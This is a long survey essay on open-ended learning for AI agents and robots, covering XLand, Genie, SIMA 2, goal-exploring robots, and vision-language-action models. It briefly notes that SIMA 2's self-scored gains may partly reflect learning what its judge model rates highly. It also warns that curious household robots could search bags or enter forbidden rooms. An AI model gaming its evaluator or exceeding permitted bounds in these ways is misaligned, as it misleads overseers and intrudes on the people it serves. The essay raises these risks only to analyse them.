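The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from a generator. Expanding the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion improved AdA's scores, especially with a larger network. But the Adaptive Agents Team also found that enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were too simple. More tasks of the same kind would still rarely require a tool, so training on them would do little to teach AdA to use one.

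The size of AdA's network also limited it, as Hughes and colleagues note, so a larger agent might have kept improving for longer. A fixed simulator can also yield more novelty if it contains other learners, because each new strategy changes the problem for the others, as in AlphaGo's self-play. The Adaptive Agents Team suggests such worlds for this reason.

### Learning what to learn from

In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argue that choosing what to learn from is the missing part of general intelligence. They think the field has put too much effort into network designs and training methods, and too little into how a system gets its data. A model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot learn what the dataset leaves out. Reinforcement learning agents do explore, but only inside a simulator, which offers only what its designers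 built into it. Even XLand is a static simulator in this sense.

"General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration" proposes *generalised exploration*, which has two loops. The inner loop selects the most useful examples from the data or simulator the system already has, as prioritised level replay does. The outer loop looks for new data. The main example is a virtual assistant that orders products and books taxis. An inner loop could give it more practice at the bookings it gets wrong. If people started using a new kind of service, an outer loop would have to discover this and find or build a way for the assistant to practise using it.

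Jiang and colleagues define one model as more general than another if it meets a minimum standard on more tasks and does at least as well on every task where the other meets that standard. They call a system whose generality keeps rising an *increasingly general intelligence*, and say it will eventually overtake any system that is not one.

That conclusion doesn't follow from their definition. An agent could master a new computer game every day and never learn to translate Latin, so it would never count as more general than a program that does nothing but translate Latin adequately. Continual growth leads to wide competence only if the agent explores widely across the tasks people care about and remembers what it has learned.

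Their diagnosis of static simulators is more convincing, and AdA's plateau a few months later fits it. The outer loop is the harder part to build. Designers can use regret to rank existing tasks, but not to identify which kinds of task the simulator lacks.

### Worlds made by a neural network

Google DeepMind (2024), in announcing a world generator called Genie 2, said that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back general agents. One response is to train a model to act as the simulator, so that nobody has to program each world in advance. A Genie model starts from a text description or a picture and generates a world one video frame at a time, predicting each frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.

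Genie 2's worlds lasted up to 20 seconds and did not respond in real time, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Its successor, Genie 3, produced 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for minutes, according to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk. A user could also change a world while exploring it, for example by adding a waterfall to a cliff.

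*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version of Genie in October, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google's Gemini models now interpret prompts and plan events, which helps keep the world coherent. However, Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, lists serious limits for training: objects can change or disappear as the simulation runs, interactions between several independent agents are often wrong, and a session lasts only about a minute.

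A learned world also makes success harder to check. XLand's program records where every object is, so it can test exactly whether the yellow sphere is near the black cube. Genie outputs pictures and sound, from which a person or an automated system must judge whether the agent has completed its task.

### SIMA

SIMA is DeepMind's agent for playing in many such worlds. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version as a shift from mastering single games to building one agent that follows instructions in all of them. It could carry out short commands such as "go to the campfire" but could not reason or reply. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. The new agent sees the same screen as a human player and produces keyboard presses and mouse movements.

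The team trained SIMA 2 mainly on recordings of people playing, with written instructions attached. They added examples of reasoning and dialogue generated by Gemini, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Without this training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate in those games and came close to that of experienced human players working under the same time limits.

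The harder test used games that SIMA 2 had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories tested, compared with two for its predecessor. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, so the team also used ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024. SIMA 2 could find campfires and use unfamiliar menus there. People new to each game tried a sample of its tasks and succeeded 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team says SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warns against a close comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to search badly.

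SIMA 2 lost some of its other abilities as it learned to play games. Its final scores were lower than the original Gemini model's by 8.4% on a programming test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression and says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, but the loss in programming was only 4.0% before that stage. This is a modest form of the forgetting that Sutton wants OaK to avoid.

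### Practice without people

The SIMA Team also had the agent practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model views the game and proposes tasks that look achievable, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the first model can focus on tasks the agent does badly. This is close to what Jeff Clune, a member of the team, had proposed in his plan for AI-generating algorithms.

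SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience. However, the same model supplied the training scores and judged the result, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. A second test, in which people told the agent what to do next, is better evidence. The version that had practised got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

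The team then trained SIMA 2 in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks. By Gemini's scoring, practice in generated worlds therefore improved the agent in worlds of a different kind. The tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, which is among the simpler things an agent can do.

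The SIMA Team suggests that such an agent could go on inventing and learning tasks endlessly. A few rounds of practice cannot show this, and AdA also looked open-ended for its first month. The team also describes Genie as having achieved Clune's goal of a universal world model, which can produce any kind of environment. This claim is premature, because even the newest Genie supports only a minute of play. An agent could not learn to build ASKA's shelter there, since building it takes much longer than that.

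### From generated worlds to robots

Evidence that these skills carry over to robots is thin. Google's *Project Genie* says that AGI needs systems that can handle the diversity of the real world, and it includes robotics among the intended uses for Genie. The SIMA Team mentions robots only as an eventual application. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and is open-minded about its potential for robotics. But NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him as saying that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

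Google has shown a robot benefiting from rehearsal in a more conventional simulator, one with explicit physics. In Rao (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot has to throw drink cans into a pedal bin. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, builds a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, and practises balancing on three legs there before the real robot presses the pedal. The model makes good use of a simulation it built for itself, as Javed wants agents to do, but this is a single demonstration.

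Rao's example with a learned world takes place entirely within that world. Argon steers simulated robot hands in video generated by Gemini Omni until they have arranged five Scrabble tiles to spell "ARGON". Google DeepMind describes its work combining Genie 4 with robotics, in which Argon writes a plan and Genie renders it, as an early exploration. A video of a hand lifting a cup can look right but not show how much force would hold the cup without crushing it. To find out whether practice in generated worlds helps, researchers would have to train two copies of a robot's controller, one with that practice and one without, and test both on real objects that neither had handled.

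## Robots that choose their own goals

Developmental roboticists take the infant as their model and let a physical robot practise on whatever is within reach. A baby that has learned to grasp a spoon can bang it, drop it or use it to pull something closer, so each new skill creates problems that nobody had to specify.

### Brooks and the case for a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in the 1980s that engineers should build intelligence up from sensing and movement. Mobile robots of the time usually built a model of the room and planned a route before moving, which was slow and went wrong if somebody moved a chair. Brooks connected sensors to motors more directly, in layers. In his robot Allen, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third steered it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, the higher ones could override the lower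 ones, and none of them needed a map. Brooks said that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can sense its surroundings again has little need to store a description of them.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only about 450 million more to produce people. He concluded that acting in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do that.

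Later experience supports half of this argument. Engineers still find it harder to make a robot clear a table than to make a computer play chess. But chess programs never had to learn to clear a table first, so machines need not acquire abilities in the order that animals evolved them. People also wrote every layer of Brooks's early robots, so Allen never gained an ability that its designers had not given it.

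### Learning like a child

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The psychologist Jean Piaget supplied a theory of how such a mind might develop. He described knowledge as a set of *schemas*, repeatable patterns of action such as grasping. A baby *assimilates* a new rattle if its usual grasp works, and *accommodates* a large ball by changing the grasp.

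*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews programs based on this theory. Gary Drescher's program, from around 1990, stored schemas made up of a context, an action and a result. For example, a schema might record that the hand was at X, moved back, and was then at Y. The program could chain schemas together and invent new ones. About ten years later, according to Sigaud and colleagues, Juyang Weng and colleagues made it a principle of developmental robotics that programmers should not know the robot's future tasks.

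A robot without tasks needs some other reason to act, and roboticists usually give it an intrinsic motivation. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds: seeking novelty (things unlike those in the robot's memory), surprise (things it predicted wrongly) or competence (getting better at reaching a goal).

### Exploring by setting goals

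Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group at Inria, the French computing research institute, worked first on robots that were curious about their own actions and then on robots that set themselves goals. The group made this change because most movements a robot arm can make touch nothing, so a robot that picks movements at random mainly learns how its arm moves through empty air. A robot that picks results to aim for, such as a new position for a cup, soon concentrates on movements that affect objects.

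Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, set out the method. For a household robot at a table, one round would go as follows:

1. The robot observes where everything is.
2. It chooses an object, then a random goal for that object, such as sliding the cup 20 centimetres to the left.
3. It searches its memory for the movement that came closest to this result from a similar starting point, and alters that movement slightly.
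4. It makes the movement and records what happened to every object it can track.
5. In one round out of five, it skips the alteration and uses the result to measure its progress with that object.

The fourth step lets the robot learn from failure. If the cup slides to the right, the robot has missed its goal but has learned how to push a cup to the right. If its elbow knocks a spoon, the robot has found its first way to move spoons.

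### Measuring learning progress

The robot needs a rule for choosing objects in the second step. Forestier and colleagues use *learning progress*, the rate at which the robot's error is falling:

r = ‖g − o′‖ − ‖g − o‖.

Here g is the goal, o is the latest result, and o′ is the result the robot got when it last tried the most similar goal. The bars stand for distance, so r is the old error minus the new one. Suppose the household robot tries each of three goals four times:

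| Goal | Errors in centimetres | Progress after each new attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the edge of the table (mastered) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Slide the cup to a mark (learnable) | 20, 14, 10, 8 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
| Make the cat sit on a mark (impossible) | 90, 60, 110, 90 | 30, −50, 20 | 0 |

In the group's simulations, the agent chooses a goal at random 20% of the time and otherwise in proportion to its average progress on each goal. The household robot would therefore spend about 87% of its attempts on the cup and 7% on each of the other goals. As the robot masters the cup, it makes less progress on it. If average progress falls to 1 on the cup and is 3 on a newly discovered drawer, the drawer gets 65% of the attempts and the cup 25%.

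A robot that looked for large errors would keep chasing the cat. Choosing by regret, as in generated worlds, would also avoid the cat, but calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score, whereas learning progress can be calculated from the robot's own records. Learning progress can still mislead the robot in the short run, since the cat's first move from 90 to 60 looks like excellent progress. It also cannot distinguish an impossible goal from one the robot has not yet begun to achieve. A drawer the robot has never managed to open scores zero, as the cat does, so some of the choices have to be random.

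### A ball at the end of a chain

Forestier and colleagues tested the method on Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid with a hook at the end of its left arm. Two joysticks stood in front of it, but the researchers did not tell it that these were tools. The right joystick controlled a small toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. A fast ball switched on lights, and a ball that hit the arena's edge made a sound. The left joystick controlled nothing. Poppy also tracked eight things it could not affect, including two robots that moved at random.

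Each run consisted of 20,000 movements. The table gives the median percentage of possible positions (or of light and sound levels) that the robot had produced by the end, for each of six ways of choosing what to do.

| How the robot chose | Right joystick | Toy robot | Ball | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object with the most learning progress | 18 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Random object | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
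| Order fixed by an engineer | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Always the ball | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random goals for all objects at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random movements | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robots that always aimed for the ball hardly ever moved it. The successful ones learned to move other objects first. Random arm movements hit the left joystick 2.9% of the time. That joystick was useless in itself, but practising with it led the arm to the right joystick 3.3% of the time, and practising with the right one moved the toy robot 23% of the time. These results from physical robots support Stanley, Lehman and Clune's view that aiming straight at a distant goal can prevent a learner from reaching it.

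Setting separate goals for each object helped more than using learning progress to choose among them. Robots that chose objects at random also learned to use the joystick, and in a simulated version with no uncontrollable objects they explored as well as the others. Learning progress was most useful when there was a lot to ignore, as there would be in a house. On the robot, it performed about as well as the engineer's order, but in a Minecraft version the engineer's order had the higher median on every measure.

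How the robot altered its movements also mattered a great deal. It changed only what came after the target object had started to move, so it kept the part of the movement that reached the tool. In simulation, agents with this rule moved a stick in 95% of the attempts aimed at it, compared with 7% for agents that altered the whole movement.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) report that 5,000 movements took about ten hours. At that pace, 20,000 movements would take about 40 hours. That many movements provide far less experience than AdA's 100 billion steps. The 2022 program was also simple enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

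### Does intelligence need a body?

The Minecraft version is also relevant to Brooks's argument because it shows that the method needs a world where actions have consequences, but not a physical one. The agent had to find a pickaxe, break some blocks and push a cart up a slope. Agents acting at random never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes, while agents that explored goals usually moved it within 40,000.

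Some researchers make the stronger claim that a mind cannot form real concepts without a body, because a word such as "fragile" gets its meaning from what happens when things are dropped. But many people who have never had the use of their limbs develop ordinary intelligence. Defenders can reply that these people still have senses, and families who respond to them. This is a good reply, but it weakens the requirement from handling objects with a body to interacting in some way, which software can also do.

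It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the physical world could supply problems for much longer than a static simulator such as XLand. The world contains detail that no programmer put there, and a robot can learn from the results of its mistakes without anyone having to program the feedback.

### What the engineers had prepared

Poppy's own world was much smaller, with only seven things the robot could control, counting its own hand, the lights and the sound. Engineers had written the perception system that tracked these things and had decided that every goal would be a path for an object or a level of light or sound. Poppy chose among these goals but could not invent a new kind, such as stacking, which would have been a new space of goals in Sigaud and colleagues' terms.

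The engineers had also designed the setup to reset itself, with a sloped arena that rolled the ball back towards the centre and joysticks that sprang upright. A household robot that practises with cups will eventually break one, and a person will have to clean up and replace it. Motors also wear out. Because physical robots can only practise in real time, the group ran six copies of the setup side by side to collect enough data.

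Poppy stored its skills as remembered movements, each paired with its result. Forestier and colleagues acknowledge that this method generalises less well than a single trained network would. It might also fail in settings where only a few of the goals are possible at any one time.

### Inventing goals in words

According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), it is a major open challenge to build autotelic agents (from the Greek words for "self" and "goal"), which must learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals. Poppy could generate, select and achieve goals, within limits, but engineers had supplied the representation. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), a robot learns this representation, a space of possible goals, by observing what another agent does.

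Language offers a larger space of goals, because a speaker can combine familiar words to describe something that has never happened. In 2020, Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues applied this idea to an agent in a simulated playground. A partner described what the agent had just done, and the agent recombined the words into goals of its own. After hearing about growing an animal, for example, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant.

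*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned to carry out spoken commands through curiosity. It mastered practised commands significantly sooner than new ones, and went through a playful phase in which it acted without achieving the stated goal.

An agent built on a large language model does not need to be taught the words for its goals first. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that such an agent can write out a whole goal in plain language, whereas earlier curiosity methods attached rewards to individual actions.

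### Keeping the goals useful

A robot free to choose its own goals may choose useless or unwelcome ones. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a curious robot can become fixated on anything that surprises it. It might search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. In a laboratory with a few toys, whatever the robot learns is likely to be something the experimenters later ask for, but in a house it could learn far more than anyone will ever want it to.

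Two European Union projects have worked on robots that choose their own goals. GOAL-Robots (Goal-based Open-ended Autonomous Learning) built its agents around goals they generated themselves. The later PILLAR-Robots project, which funded Baldassarre and colleagues' work, added a way to connect those goals to what people want.

One framework distinguishes purposes, desires and goals. A *purpose* is what a person wants, such as sorted fruit. A *desire* is the robot's internal version of that purpose, which has to make sense in any environment. A *goal* is a particular state of a particular place, such as bananas in the basket in one kitchen or pears on a plate in another. Designers build in some desires, called *needs*, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot acquires others, called *missions*, from its users. A purpose can also be broad, such as learning everything possible about handling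 fruit and vegetables, in which case the robot still has to find its own goals.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, used language models to turn a request into missions. One model questions the user until the user confirms that it has understood. A second divides the purpose into missions with weights, and a third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that reaches zero when the mission is complete. For a red apple that belongs on the right half of a table, the drive was

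max(0, 0.5 − x),

where x is the apple's position from left to right. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the apple is halfway across. The robot learns actions that reduce its drives, and anyone can read the formula to see what it is trying to do.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 vague requests, such as asking for the apples to go "where they belong". The models often misunderstood these requests unless they could ask the user questions. When they could, they reached a good description after an average of 4.5 rounds of conversation, or three if the user also supplied a picture. Even so, 6 of 15 sets of drives for stacking cylinders by size were invalid, mostly because the conversation had left some ambiguity unresolved. The team noticed that the models produced different drives from a vague purpose each time they ran, which could serve as a signal to ask more questions.

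In the final test, a robot had to put a cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It usually succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum, though Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues do not report simulated and physical runs separately. This shows that drives can direct a robot towards an assigned task. A robot that keeps inventing goals for months is a harder case, and nobody has yet shown that its goals would keep serving a given purpose.

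*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) adds that alignment gets harder when the robot is meant for general use, because its users will have different goals. In one family, a parent might want the toys put away and a child might want them left out.

### Robots that write their own exercises

By 2026, language models could propose exercises for a robot and write the programs to carry them out. RATs, a system described by Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, plays before anyone gives it a task. A language model looks at the scene and suggests things to try, and the system scores each suggestion by novelty times difficulty:

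score = 1/√(n + 1) × 4s(1 − s).

For a task with one object and one skill, n is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object, and s is how often the skill succeeds. After three attempts, a skill that works half the time scores 0.5, one that works 95% of the time scores about 0.1, and one that never works scores zero. Like learning progress, this rule steers the robot away from skills it has mastered and skills it cannot perform. But it measures difficulty rather than improvement, so a skill that works half the time by luck keeps the highest difficulty score however long the robot practises.

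RATs saves each successful program in a library and never retrains the language model. After 50 rounds of play in simulation, it solved 43.8% of new simulated tasks, compared with 23.2% for an earlier agent that had not played. Much of the difference came from better planning and checking. In a separate comparison, RATs scored 36.3% with no play, 38.3% after random play and 44.3% after curious play. Curious play therefore added eight percentage points, six of which came from choosing exercises well rather than at random.

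Zhang and colleagues then gave the library to a physical robot arm, which had done no playing itself. The arm succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts to pick up a cube or put it in a bowl, up from 24 without the library, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Other recent systems practise on real robots, but people choose their tasks. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a coding agent receives an instruction and a limited number of attempts, and keeps programs and notes about what worked. It also asks a human operator to rearrange the objects to check whether its program still works. In *CHASE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use curiosity to get past obstacles in an assigned task. If asked for a mug it cannot see, their robot might infer that the mug is in a drawer, find that it has no skill for opening drawers, and learn one. It completed 50% to 80% of simulated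 tasks in which it lacked both the object's location and a necessary skill.

These systems have partly overcome one of Poppy's limits, because engineers no longer have to define every space of goals by hand. The physical limits remain. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) put robot controllers in open-ended scenarios where they had to find something useful to do. Agents that plan with language models usually found sensible tasks but then got stuck on them, and one repeated the same step until time ran out. RATs can combine only the basic movements its programmers supplied, so it might choose tying a shoelace as a goal but have no command fine enough to do it.

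## Robots trained on large datasets

Most of the robotics industry trains robots to imitate examples instead of letting them discover useful movements by playing. Companies collect huge numbers of these examples, many recorded while a person steers a robot through a task, and train one network on them. Robots trained this way can fold shirts and tie knots, which is far beyond what Poppy learned with its joysticks, but people choose nearly everything these robots learn.

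*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the trend to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions. Lee compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could handle many tasks without separate training for each.

### From a picture to a movement

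Researchers call such a network a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence. If someone asked a household robot running π0.7 to clear the table, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The robot collects pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds, and the positions of its joints.
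2. A planning network turns the request into a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup". An image generator can also draw how the scene should look after that step.
3. A network with 4 billion parameters combines all this into an internal description. It started as Gemma 3, a Google model trained on pictures and text, so it already connected the word "cup" with pictures of cups.
4. A smaller network, the *action expert*, turns the description into the next 50 motor commands.
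5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new sequence based on newer pictures.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each sequence of 50 commands covers one second. The robot replaces the sequence with a new one after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds. The random start lets it settle on one movement when several would work. For example, a hand can go around a vase on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths runs straight into the vase.

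Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the average of

log π_θ(a | o, C),

where a is the stretch of movement that followed in a recording, o is what the robot had recently observed, and C is the prompt. In other words, training makes the recorded movement more probable in the recorded situation. The formula contains no reward, so a recording in which an operator drops a cup counts as something to imitate.

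Developers usually discard poor recordings. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. To test this, they trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry recordings, with and without labels. Adding worse recordings could make the model worse when there were no labels, but the model trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell.

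### Where the examples come from

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. This takes a lot of labour. Ten operators in one of Ai and colleagues' tests had spent an average of 375 hours each at the controls. π0.7 also learned from public robot datasets, recordings of earlier models controlling robots, videos of people doing tasks, and pictures and text from the web.

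Human video is much cheaper to collect in bulk than robot recordings. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video, which the company equates to about 170 years of waking life. The DeepCybo Team's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained in stages. In the first stage, all the examples of physical activity came from human videos, with hand movements reconstructed from the footage. Robot recordings were added only in a later stage.

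Like Genie's videos, these recordings leave out force, and a robot's gripper differs from a human hand. PhysBrain 1.5 averaged 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about level with leading commercial models, but the DeepCybo Team offers only selected examples as evidence that it can produce movements. A model can do well on such tests, for instance by answering correctly that a cup is about to fall, and still be unable to catch the cup.

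### Unfamiliar kitchens and a borrowed skill

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. Each of the 14 tests had three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than the company's two previous models. It could also follow instructions that went against patterns in its training data. The recordings always showed dishes going into a dish bin and rubbish into a rubbish bin, but π0.7 could do the opposite when asked.

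A harder test required π0.7 to transfer a skill from one robot to another. The company had collected its shirt-folding data on a pair of small, light arms and had none from a pair of heavy industrial arms. π0.7 folded shirts with the industrial arms in 80% of attempts. The ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. In the recorded data, operators usually tilted the small arms' gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but π0.7 lowered the larger gripper straight down, which suited the longer arms better.

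The team also asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After the team trained the planning network on several of these coaching sessions, the robot could do the task without a coach, and nobody had to steer its arms at any stage.

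After a long search, the company found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some related recordings in a public dataset. So air fryers were not new to the robot. Ai and colleagues say it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data, and that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" familiar skills. They argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation.

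Remixing is useful because a robot that has learned 50 actions and 200 objects faces 10,000 combinations, more than any company could demonstrate. But it is less reliable. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. A household robot that succeeded at each chore 90% of the time would complete five in a row 59% of the time. At 70%, it would do so only 17% of the time.

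### What practice adds

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, which used reinforcement learning to improve on its demonstrations through practice. The company trained a separate specialist model for each of several tasks, including making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It then included recordings of their practice in the training data for π0.7, a single general model. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates and was faster at folding laundry and building boxes.

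Ai and colleagues also trained a version of π0.7 without recordings of robots working on their own. It did worse on all of these jobs, particularly in speed. This is good evidence that practice adds something human demonstrations lack. A later method from the company speeds up precise work after only a few hours of practice.

However, people chose the jobs, scored the recordings and decided when to train the next model. A robot that drops a cup will not get better at holding cups until someone installs an improved version. This way of learning is much closer to AlphaFold's separate training phase than to the continual learning that Sutton wants.

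Physical Intelligence's customers now run this cycle themselves. They collect demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Engineers carry out the search for new data, which Jiang and colleagues called the outer loop of exploration. The customers' machines include a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah and a two-armed robot that, after four days of work by its makers, smooths parts used in its own assembly. The company gives no success rates for either. Investors are still optimistic. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company was seeking at least $1 billion in October.

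### Google's humanoids

Google DeepMind introduced its own vision-language-action (VLA) model in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions controlled only the upper half. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a robot called Apollo 2 that walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and puts it in a bin on the bottom shelf. With five-fingered hands, it can tie knots and seal a plastic bag.

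Google divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 handles conversation with the user, plans tasks that last several minutes and checks progress, while a VLA produces the movements. A smaller version runs on the robot and can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. This is useful to companies that own several kinds of robot.

Parada admits that the robots still need to move faster but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell from the announcement how reliably Apollo 2 handles the watering can. The examples show that one model can control very different bodies, but they are weaker evidence of reliability than Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, which included a comparison with humans.

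### LeCun's alternative: predict first, then choose

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants robots to work out what their actions would lead to before choosing one. In a position paper, LeCun (2022) proposed a design for an autonomous agent driven partly by intrinsic motivation. It has six modules:

- *perception* estimates the current state of the world;
- the *world model* predicts what would follow from imagined actions;
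- the *actor* proposes actions and looks for the best sequence;
- the *cost* module calculates a single number for the agent's "discomfort";
- *short-term memory* keeps track of states and their costs;
- the *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the modules should be differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change its predicted discomfort and improve the action accordingly.

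The built-in drives belong to the cost module, which has two parts, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. Designers fix the *intrinsic cost*, which learning cannot change. A trainable *critic* predicts its future value. In a household robot, the intrinsic cost might rise when the battery runs low or the robot hits something. The critic could then learn that a blocked path to the charger leads to a higher intrinsic cost an hour later.

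Fixed drives would prevent a robot from learning to disregard a safety rule. They also make the designers' job much harder, because a formula for battery charge is far easier to write than one for whether the family is happy with the kitchen. The PILLAR-Robots researchers had the same problem with vague requests.

### Predicting without drawing every leaf

LeCun's world model would use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the scene. The summary can keep the path of a moving ball and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A simulator such as Genie has to produce every pixel of the next frame, including those details.

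Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project that included LeCun, trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to reduce

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁.

Here x is the clip with parts hidden and y is the complete clip. The encoder E turns a clip into lists of numbers. The predictor P uses these lists and the locations Δ of the hidden parts to predict the numbers for those parts. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the target. If the prediction is (2, 5, 1) and the target is (2, 4, 3), the loss is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

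The network could make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same numbers. To prevent this, the targets come from Ē, a slower-changing copy of the encoder, and training cannot adjust the targets directly.

### Two unfamiliar laboratories

A robot cannot learn from video alone what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which were not labelled with the task or whether the robot had succeeded. The predictor learned to use the current picture, the gripper's position and a proposed movement to estimate the numbers the encoder would produce for the next picture.

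A person directs the arm by supplying a picture of the desired result. The program uses the predictor to test hundreds of random movements, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to that picture, and generates new candidates near them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again.

The team tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 VLA trained on over a million robot episodes and then on the whole dataset from which the 62 hours came. Each figure in the table is an average over 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

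| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box while holding it | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 performed very well given how little robot data it used. But the exact percentages deserve little weight, because the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it in a separate test, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. Either the two tests differed in some other way or chance played a large part. Octo was also a much weaker baseline than π0.7 would be.

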